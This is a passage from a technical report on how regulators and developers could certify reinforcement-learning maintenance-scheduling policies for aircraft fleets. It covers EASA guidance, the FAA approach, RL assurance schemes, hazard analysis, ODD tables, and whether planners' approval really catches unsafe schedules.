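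EASA accepts that applicants can instead calculate a limit from a large, separate test set, however complicated the network is. With 10,000 independent test months, a standard formula puts the true share of bad months within 1.4 percentage points of the measured share, with 95% confidence. In objective LM-14, EASA asks applicants to use the test set to confirm the limit they proposed earlier.

Both calculations apply only to the conditions the sample came from, so 10,000 good months at the original failure rates don't show how the policy would perform if parts failed twice as often. The applicant needs a separate result for each failure rate in the declared range, or a justified estimate of how often each rate will occur.

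### What EASA asks about stability and robustness

Changed conditions come under other objectives in Issue 02. The last column of this table suggests what each could mean for a fleet policy.

| Objective | What EASA asks for | Possible test of a fleet policy |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analysis of whether small changes in training alter the result | Train several networks with different random seeds and compare them |
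| LM-12 | Stable output when inputs fluctuate, across the whole ODD | Add errors to sensor readings and RUL forecasts at every failure rate in the range |
| LM-13 | Robust behaviour in adverse conditions, including cases outside the ODD and deliberately difficult ones | Freeze the policy, test it at and beyond the harshest failure rates, and search for combinations of events that defeat it |

EASA sets no numerical pass mark for any of these. The applicant has to define and document acceptable levels for its own use case. A 3.2% performance loss therefore does not by itself show whether a policy meets the guidance. The operator would have to state in advance how much loss it could accept, in which measure, and why that loss is safe.

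EASA wrote these objectives with supervised learning in mind. Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, which do not affect the next image, a maintenance policy's decisions change the fleet it must schedule the following day. If a forecast is ten flights too long, the policy may postpone a repair until it conflicts with another aircraft's inspection and lengthens the queue. A test that changes one input and checks one output would miss this chain of effects, so a fleet policy needs tests that simulate months of operation.

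For safety-related uses, EASA also wants test data that share nothing with the training data and ideally come from real operation, with synthetic data as a supplement. The one exception it has identified so far is for networks that imitate an accurate existing model, which may be tested entirely on data from that model. RL maintenance policies have run only in simulation, so their developers would have to collect operational data or persuade the regulator that the simulator is accurate enough to supply the test data.

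The simulator could need its own evidence, because objective LM-03 requires applicants who want credit for the training environment to qualify it. For an RL policy, the natural reading is that this environment includes the simulated fleet and its assumed failure rates and repair times.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour over a very large range of inputs, so statistical testing alone does not meet EASA's objectives. Researchers have therefore turned to mathematical proof. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

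A comparable property for a fleet would be that the network never assigns a ten-hour mission to an aircraft with nine hours left before an inspection. Engineers could prove this without simulating the fleet, but not that queues stay short when failures double, because queue length also depends on repairs, deliveries and missions. EASA calls formal methods promising but says that, so far, they seem limited to local evaluations.

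EASA also commissioned research on how applicants could meet its hardest objectives. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) report in *MLEAP* on two years of work covering more than 80 published methods and tools for judging whether data are complete and representative. They tried the most suitable ones and concluded that none was enough alone and all needed expert interpretation. They also warn that some measures meant to predict good generalisation rise when generalisation gets worse.

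The report's three test cases were transcription of air traffic control speech, detection of damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu. None involved a policy that learns by trial and error or schedules maintenance. The report gives the researchers' opinion and is not binding on EASA.

### Which European texts cover reinforcement learning?

| Text | Status | Coverage of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1321/2014 | Binding | Applies to the CAMO's decisions whatever method it uses |
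| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Advisory | First stage of analysis only |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed | None yet |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft of advisory guidance | Included |
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Binding on those who write EU aviation rules | Does not depend on the learning method |

Issue 02 covers RL only in part and leaves the rest to a later edition. EASA states that the first stage, trustworthiness analysis, applies to every kind of learning, so the developer of an RL policy can already use it to define the users, tasks and operating conditions, and to assess safety, security and ethics. The detailed objectives on training and testing do not formally cover RL.

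Issue 02 also excludes models that keep learning in service, and EASA asks applicants to confirm that their system cannot do this. This rules out methods like Lemmel and colleagues' networks, which adjust their own weights during use. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a frozen network that receives a continually updated estimate of the failure rate. Its weights stay the same, but the system as a whole adapts to new data, so a developer should raise the question with EASA early.

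NPA 2025-07 is a Notice of Proposed Amendment, which EASA publishes for comment before changing its rules. EASA says the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, with RL to follow. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work included the first proposal but not a second.

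The second proposal matters more for fleet maintenance. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking task, lists Regulation 1321/2014 among the rules to amend and CAMOs among the organisations affected. Until those amendments take effect, CAMOs have general duties but no binding requirements specific to AI.

Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper adds RL, systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and level 3 automation. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and still described the document as a proposal in September. EASA's announcement does not set out the new objectives for RL.

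*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, summarises the draft's opening chapters. According to the post, EASA would assess whether the scenarios used in development, as well as the data, are correct, complete and representative. This suits RL, which learns from simulated scenarios. For a fleet policy, complete scenarios would presumably have to include higher failure rates, late parts and sudden demand.

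The post describes two other ideas. Applicants could run a system in shadow operation to gather real-world evidence. They could also have the required assurance level lowered by one if they show that the system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. To get this reduction for a maintenance policy, a developer would need to show fewer dangerous failures in service.

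Article 108 of the AI Act connects these documents to EU law. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As EASA notes, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, so lawmakers must take these requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. Article 108 does not impose the requirements directly on airlines.

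Whether a scheduling policy counts as a safety component remains open. The argument that it does is strong if the policy decides when mandatory inspections happen and nobody checks its output, but much weaker if the policy only suggests which legally permitted slot to use.

### The United States and the joint standard

US airlines have a similar duty to watch for changed failure rates. Federal rules require them to continually analyse how well their maintenance programmes work and correct any deficiencies, whatever planning method they use.

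The FAA has so far preferred to handle AI in aircraft through individual projects rather than general rules. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), who all work for aerospace manufacturers that would benefit from a common system, compare its approach with EASA's in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They explain that the FAA's 2024 roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses and separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The first approvals will cover only learned AI.

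Their main example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose it partly because a wrong recommendation would do little harm. Collins described the network, its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then recorded the agreed way to show compliance in an issue paper, a document for issues that existing rules do not cover.

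A maintenance policy that only makes recommendations could follow the same pattern, with a limited role and a fixed network. But the issue paper was about equipment for aircraft. The FAA would more likely encounter ground-based planning software through its oversight of the airline's maintenance programme.

The FAA also puts more weight on the finished model than on the process that produced it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA expects applicants to turn into requirements, including the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Frozen-policy tests fit this approach well because they examine the network that the operator will use, unlike tests that train a new network for each failure rate.

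Industry groups have been writing a joint standard, SAE ARP6983 in the United States and EUROCAE ED-324 in Europe. Regulators could accept it as a way to show compliance, as they did with the existing standard for aviation software. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, it was an unfinished draft with a first release due in mid-2026, limited to assurance levels C and D. They describe a process based on training, validation and test data sets but mention no steps for checking a simulator or a reward. An RL developer could use the standard's general structure but would have to add those checks.

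The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* uses EASA's framework to fill gaps in the certification rules for small aeroplanes. It concerns equipment on the aircraft, so it offers a maintenance planner only indirect guidance.

### Military fleets

Civil rules generally do not apply to military fleets. The EU's basic aviation regulation excludes aircraft on military service, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. A developer of a system like Smart Commander would therefore answer mainly to the armed service and its airworthiness authority.

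Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. This internal directive binds the ministry's own projects but is not a law. Separate military aviation regulations make a named manager responsible for each fleet's continuing airworthiness, much as civil rules give that responsibility to a continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO).

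U.S. Department of Defense Instruction 4151.22 (2020) directs the military services to use condition-based maintenance and to act on evidence of need. This supports using failure forecasts to decide when to maintain equipment, but the instruction is not a standard for approving a learned policy. A separate department manual from December 2024 covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems.

Military operators may also accept risks that an airline could not. F-35s already fly with some failed parts while they wait for replacements, and in a conflict a commander might postpone an inspection to complete a mission. A military policy therefore needs to distinguish clearly between limits that nobody may waive and those that an authorised officer can. If the network treated every limit as a penalty to weigh against mission rewards, it would be making a decision that belongs to the officer.

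## How would an assurance case for such a policy be built?

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer splits the main claim into smaller ones until a test, proof or inspection can support each one. Aviation authorities do not appear to have published a template for RL maintenance policies, but two research groups have proposed assurance schemes for RL. One ranks applications by risk and lists the evidence each rank needs, and the other sets out the order of the work.

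### The Delft certification levels

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes four levels, from D (the least demanding) to A. The level depends on the worst harm the application could foreseeably cause and on how much authority it has. At D, an error reduces safety margins, but people can compensate. At C, an error could injure a few people, at B it could kill, and at A it could kill many. Applicants must also meet the requirements of every lower level, and choose the higher level when in doubt.

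| Subject | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment | Declare that it fairly represents real operations | Prove a good degree of similarity | Test and validate the main uncertainties | Train in real operations or a high-fidelity simulator, covering all uncertainties |
| Actions | Show no forbidden actions in the most common states | Analyse sequences of actions too | Show that the policy never enters even a temporary "bad" state | Add safeguards and contingency plans |
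| Robustness | Declare that the policy is robust and tested on a fair number of cases | Test extensively over the expected range | Add safeguards against rare events | Test worst cases, and add safeguards that predict hazards and untested situations |
| Updates | Declare that existing functions still work | Repeat the extensive robustness tests | Certify again after retraining | Certify again after any change |

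Similar demands apply to the "agent" that carries out the policy's decisions. For a fleet, this would include the repair crews, because a policy trained with fast crews may plan badly for slow ones.

At level D, a developer could declare a policy robust without testing it under different failure rates. Level C would require something like a test of the frozen policy across the expected range of failure rates. But Ribeiro and colleagues give no numbers, so two applicants could disagree widely about what "extensive" means.

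The requirements for the algorithm are hard to meet at level B. A policy stored as a table needs a full analysis of which action each state leads to. A neural network may be used only for combinations of state and action that the applicant has already tested. A 12-aircraft fleet has far too many states to test, so on a literal reading no network for it could reach level B. A regulator would have to accept tests on representative groups of states instead. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the scheme as an initial framework and have not yet tried it on an application in its final stage of development.

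They rate maintenance anywhere from low to high on both criticality and autonomy. A policy's level therefore depends on which tasks it schedules and who makes the final decision.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, an assurance method for supervised learning, to RL. Its example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods while avoiding one obstacle and several unsafe zones.

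1. Safety scoping: the team sets safety requirements for the system. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. Requirements for the policy: the team translates the system's requirements into requirements for the learned component. With RL, these mostly concern sequences of actions, because a single action is hard to judge alone.
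3. Data management: the simulator supplies the training data, so the team has to justify its accuracy and coverage. The developers write plans for training and internal testing. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers cannot see.
4. Model learning: the developers train the policy, record the reward function and other design choices, and run their own tests. The vehicle reached its goal in 60.2% of 1,000 trials.
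5. Verification: the separate team carries out its plan.
6. Deployment: the team tests the policy inside the complete system and logs the events that lead up to each error.

In stage 5, the verification team ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified model for probabilistic model checking.

| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
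|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. The example shows why a separate team should test difficult starting points. For a fleet, such a test could start the month with full repair bays and several aircraft close to their inspection limits.

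The tests do not establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement in general, or that it fails to meet it near the obstacle. With 500 trials, the 95% interval around 60.8% runs from about 56% to 65%, and the interval around 57.6% also includes 60%. If the measured rate stayed at 60.8%, showing that the true rate exceeds 60% would take about 10,000 trials. The limit of 20 time steps applies to every mission, but Imrie and colleagues compare it with an average, which could be below 20 even if many missions took longer.

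The example does not test the step from simulator to reality either. Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They only describe stage 6 and leave a physical robot to future work.

### Hazards in a maintenance organisation

A worked example can combine the two schemes. Suppose a frozen policy serves the fleet of 12 aircraft and six repair bays from earlier examples. Each morning it proposes which aircraft should enter the bays and for which tasks, and a planner approves or changes the proposal. The first step is to identify what could go wrong.

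*Hazards and Safety Barriers related with CBM technologies* (Bieber, Lee and Mitici, 2020) reports on a session that the ReMAP project held with ten KLM specialists. The specialists identified 150 hazards, insights and obstacles, from which the project drew 39 operational hazards. The paper's count by job lists 41, apparently because two hazards have two parts. Of these, 12 concern the staff who decide what work is needed and ten concern mechanics, but only four concern the staff who plan when the work happens. The specialists also struggled to imagine hazards from technology that did not yet exist. The list is therefore a useful start for a scheduling policy but is unlikely to be complete.

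Bieber and colleagues also describe an incident in which scheduling decisions played a large part. In April 2017, a Boeing 787 flying from London to Delhi lost cabin pressure and made an emergency descent. Mechanics had replaced a part of its right air-conditioning system 11 days earlier, and the next day the monitoring system reported a possible leak. The maintenance centre ordered a check, with a deadline that fell six days after the incident. The alert came back on each of the next 15 flights, but staff had seen false alerts of this type before and did not bring the check forward. Before the incident flight, an engineer switched off the left air-conditioning system, as the rules allowed, and the right system then failed.

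A mask that enforces legal limits would not have prevented this, because the danger came from two faults on the same aircraft. The hazard list for the worked example therefore includes combinations of deferred tasks.

| Hazard | Source | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast misses a developing fault | KLM session | Keep a conventional inspection, at a longer interval |
| The policy keeps postponing a task despite repeated alerts | 787 incident | Send the task to an engineer after a set number of alerts |
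| Two permitted deferrals affect systems that back each other up | 787 incident | Check all open faults on the aircraft together |
| Nobody checks the forecast | KLM session | Test planners with deliberately bad proposals |
| Mechanics inspect less carefully because they trust the monitoring | KLM session | Re-inspect a sample of aircraft |
| Conditions differ from those in training | Bieber and colleagues' example of an algorithm trained only on flights over Europe | Declare an operating range, monitor it and prepare a fallback |

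The policy must not schedule airworthiness-limitation inspections, or any task whose omission could kill someone, if the example is to stay at Delft level C. Bieber and colleagues note that a single component failure in a modern airliner is almost never classed as worse than "major", which corresponds to level C. But a scheduling policy can make the same mistake on many aircraft, or on both halves of a redundant pair, so the developer must also justify level C for combinations of faults.

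### Declaring a range of failure rates

The developer next declares the policy's operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues, proposes a table format that the developer can use. Each row lists a condition and shows whether it is inside the ODD, along with its range, distribution and data source. The table below applies a shortened version to the fleet, with illustrative values.

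| Include or exclude | Condition | Range | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include | Repair bays open | 5 to 6 | From base records | Hangar log |
| Include | Delivery time for parts | 2 to 30 days | From supplier records | Stock system |
| Include | Flying per aircraft | 8 to 25 hours a month | From flight records | Flight log |
| Include | Scaling factor ε | 0.67 to 2 | Unknown, so test each value separately | Estimated from defect reports |
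| Include | Error in RUL forecasts | −10 to +10 flights | From past forecasts | Workshop findings |
| Exclude | Fleet-wide inspection order | Any | Not applicable | Airworthiness directives |

The policy must work in every combination of included values, and the operator must not use it in an excluded condition. The developer assumes that any condition missing from the table has no effect, and must check that assumption.

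In this format, one range cannot depend on another. The developer cannot specify that ε may fall to 0.67 only when five bays are open, so the example requires five bays at all times. The format also cannot describe changes over time, so a sudden rise in failures needs its own test.

A detailed table can still contain unrealistic values. In their collision-avoidance example, Werner and colleagues set the pilot's reaction time to zero, following earlier research, and assume that GPS has no error. A fleet ODD that set planners' response time to zero would have the same weakness.

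### The claim and its evidence

The main claim could be that, within the declared ODD and with a planner approving every schedule, the policy causes no more unsafe flights than the current planning method and keeps at least 70% of the fleet available in 95% of months. An unsafe flight here means one with a component past the point at which engineers say it should be removed.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
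|---|---|
| No proposal breaks an approved limit | A separate conventional program checks every proposal |
| The policy makes safe choices within those limits | Frozen-policy tests across the ODD, with the present method run on the same scenarios |
| Repairs do not overwhelm the bays | The same tests, scored by the share of months below 70% availability |
| The simulator is realistic enough | A back-test against maintenance records |
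| The operator will notice a change in failure rates | Calculated detection and false-alarm rates |
| The fallback works | Simulated handovers, and drills with staff |
| Planners catch bad proposals | Trials with deliberately bad proposals |

Five conditions have ranges, so there are 32 combinations of their extreme values. Simulating 1,000 months for each combination would take about seven and a half hours in total at the speed of Smart Commander's simulator. If 35 of the 1,000 months in one combination fell below 70% availability, the 95% upper limit on the true share of such months would be about 4.6%, and the policy would narrowly pass. The worst case may lie between the extremes, so the team should also run an adversarial search.

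The tests have to go beyond the declared range of ε because the monitor takes time to detect a change. The three-monthly alarm described earlier, set at 20 failures across all components, usually detects a doubled failure rate. But at ε = 0.67, the edge of the range, it has only a 53% chance of going off in any three-month period, compared with over 99% at ε = 0.4. The policy may therefore run outside its declared range for three months or more before anyone notices. The tests should go down to at least ε = 0.4 and show that the policy remains safe for that long, even if it becomes less efficient.

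The alarm should also come with an estimate of ε and its uncertainty. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors usually report only whether a limit has been crossed. An operator with an estimate can tell a fleet near the edge of its range from one far outside it.

After an alarm, the planners switch to a schedule designed for higher failure rates. The policy may have left the fleet with few spares and a long queue, so the handover tests should start from such states. ReMAP's hazard study also recommends checking that maintenance staff can carry out the back-up procedures.

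The policy would then enter service gradually, starting with shadow operation.

### Recertification after retraining

A retrained policy's Delft level determines how much new evidence it needs. At level C, the developer would repeat the robustness tests, which takes hours of computing. Repeating the shadow operation would take months. At level B, retraining starts a new certification unless it only adds training for new situations and the developer shows that existing behaviour is unchanged. This is difficult to show for a neural network because the same weights affect its decisions in many situations.

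One way to reduce the delay is to train and certify a second policy for high failure rates in advance. Switching to it would then require no retraining.

The assurance case may need updating even if the network stays the same. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that a fixed safety argument can become obsolete as conditions change. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems in which in-service monitoring triggers new safety evaluations. For a fleet, the triggers could include a failure-rate alarm, an amended maintenance programme or a new parts supplier.

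### A policy that acts without approval

If no planner approves the schedule, the policy has to meet the safety target alone. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are unsafe and *c* the share of those that the planner catches. The share of unsafe schedules that reach the aircraft is then

$$p\,(1 - c)$$

Suppose the target is at most one unsafe schedule in 10,000. If trials show that planners catch 90% of unsafe proposals, the policy can produce up to one unsafe proposal in 1,000 and still meet the target. By the rule of three, the developer could support that rate with 3,000 independent proposals, none of them unsafe, which would take about eight years at one proposal a day. Without a planner checking proposals, the developer would need 30,000, which would take 82 years. Only a simulator could supply that many, so the developer would need much stronger evidence that the simulator is realistic.

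An unsupervised policy would probably also move up to level B or A, depending on the tasks. It would need safeguards against rare events and, at level A, worst-case tests and software that detects untested situations. The switch to the fallback would have to be automatic. The developer would also have to find a substitute for information that planners have and the software lacks, such as a mechanic's doubts about a recent repair.

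### How much of the case does Smart Commander supply?

Si and colleagues wrote a research paper, not an application for approval, so gaps are to be expected. The comparison shows that the most relevant published test is far from supporting operational use.

| Part of the case | Status | Smart Commander evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the design | Supplied | Network sizes, rewards, training settings and pseudocode |
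| Performance in training conditions | Supplied | Averages over five seeds against two other policies |
| Declared ODD | Partial | Fleet size, bays, mission lengths and component data, but no mission rate, starting stock or delivery times |
| Tests at other failure rates | Partial | ε from 0.5 to 2, but no named measure for the 3.2% loss and no statement that the policy was frozen |
| Tracing errors to their source | Partial | Each decision belongs to one of four networks, but there is no error log |
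| Realistic simulator | Partial | Component data reportedly come from operations, but there is no comparison with maintenance records |
| Hazard analysis | Absent | None |
| Enforcement of approved limits | Absent | No inspection limits or action mask described |
| Count of unsafe flights | Absent | Mission failures and costs only |
| Combined or worst-case tests | Absent | Only ε changes in the failure-rate test |
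| Monitor and fallback | Absent | Online adaptation and uncertainty estimates are future work |
| Human approval | Absent | Collaboration with people is future work |
| Rules for retraining | Absent | None |

The rule-based policy in the same study would be a poor fallback because it did much worse at high failure rates, which is when the operator would need it.

Si and colleagues also suggest reusing the trained flight, maintenance and resource networks in new scenarios to reduce retraining. Under the Delft scheme, this would still require new tests, because a new General Commander could accept different missions that put the old Maintenance Commander in situations it has never encountered.

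The easiest improvement would be to rerun the failure-rate test with frozen policies and publish every measure. The hazard analysis and the comparison with maintenance records would take much longer and require an operator's help.

### Is a planner's approval real protection?

Planners who accept nearly every proposal may have stopped checking the proposals. The assurance case would then rely on protection that the planners no longer provide.

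Planners may rely too much on the policy's advice, a tendency known as automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks especially when their mental workload is high. A doubled failure rate would create a high workload just when the policy's proposals are most likely to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a schedule takes considerable effort if the planner has to write a new one.

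A more reliable policy could make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Kahn and colleagues' own experiment is more encouraging. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, 8.3% of cadets' answers followed its advice, compared with 18.2% of the public's. They suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but they did not assign people to training at random.

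The cadets also answered before they saw the advice, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. A planner who starts from the policy's schedule lacks that protection. The experiment did not measure omissions, in which people miss a problem because the software did not flag it. In maintenance, a planner might not notice that a task is missing from the schedule.

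Expertise probably reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, and many of the other studies used online workers who had little reason to check carefully.

A high acceptance rate does not show whether planners would catch a bad schedule, because they should accept most proposals from a good policy. The operator can test this directly by mixing deliberately bad schedules into realistic exercises, away from live aircraft. If planners catch all of 29 bad schedules, the operator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of bad schedules of that kind. Some exercises should simulate a surge in failures, and some of the bad schedules should omit a necessary task. *Measuring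 the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that such tests should also measure whether people leave correct output alone, since a planner who rejects everything would catch every error.

Planners could also choose the most urgent aircraft before they see the software's proposal, and have an alternative schedule ready so that rejecting the proposal takes little effort. Explanations from the software are a less certain remedy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

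The assurance case should therefore credit human approval only with the share of unsafe proposals that planners catch in exercises. If planners caught 50% of unsafe proposals instead of 90%, the policy in the earlier example would need 15,000 safe proposals as evidence instead of 3,000.
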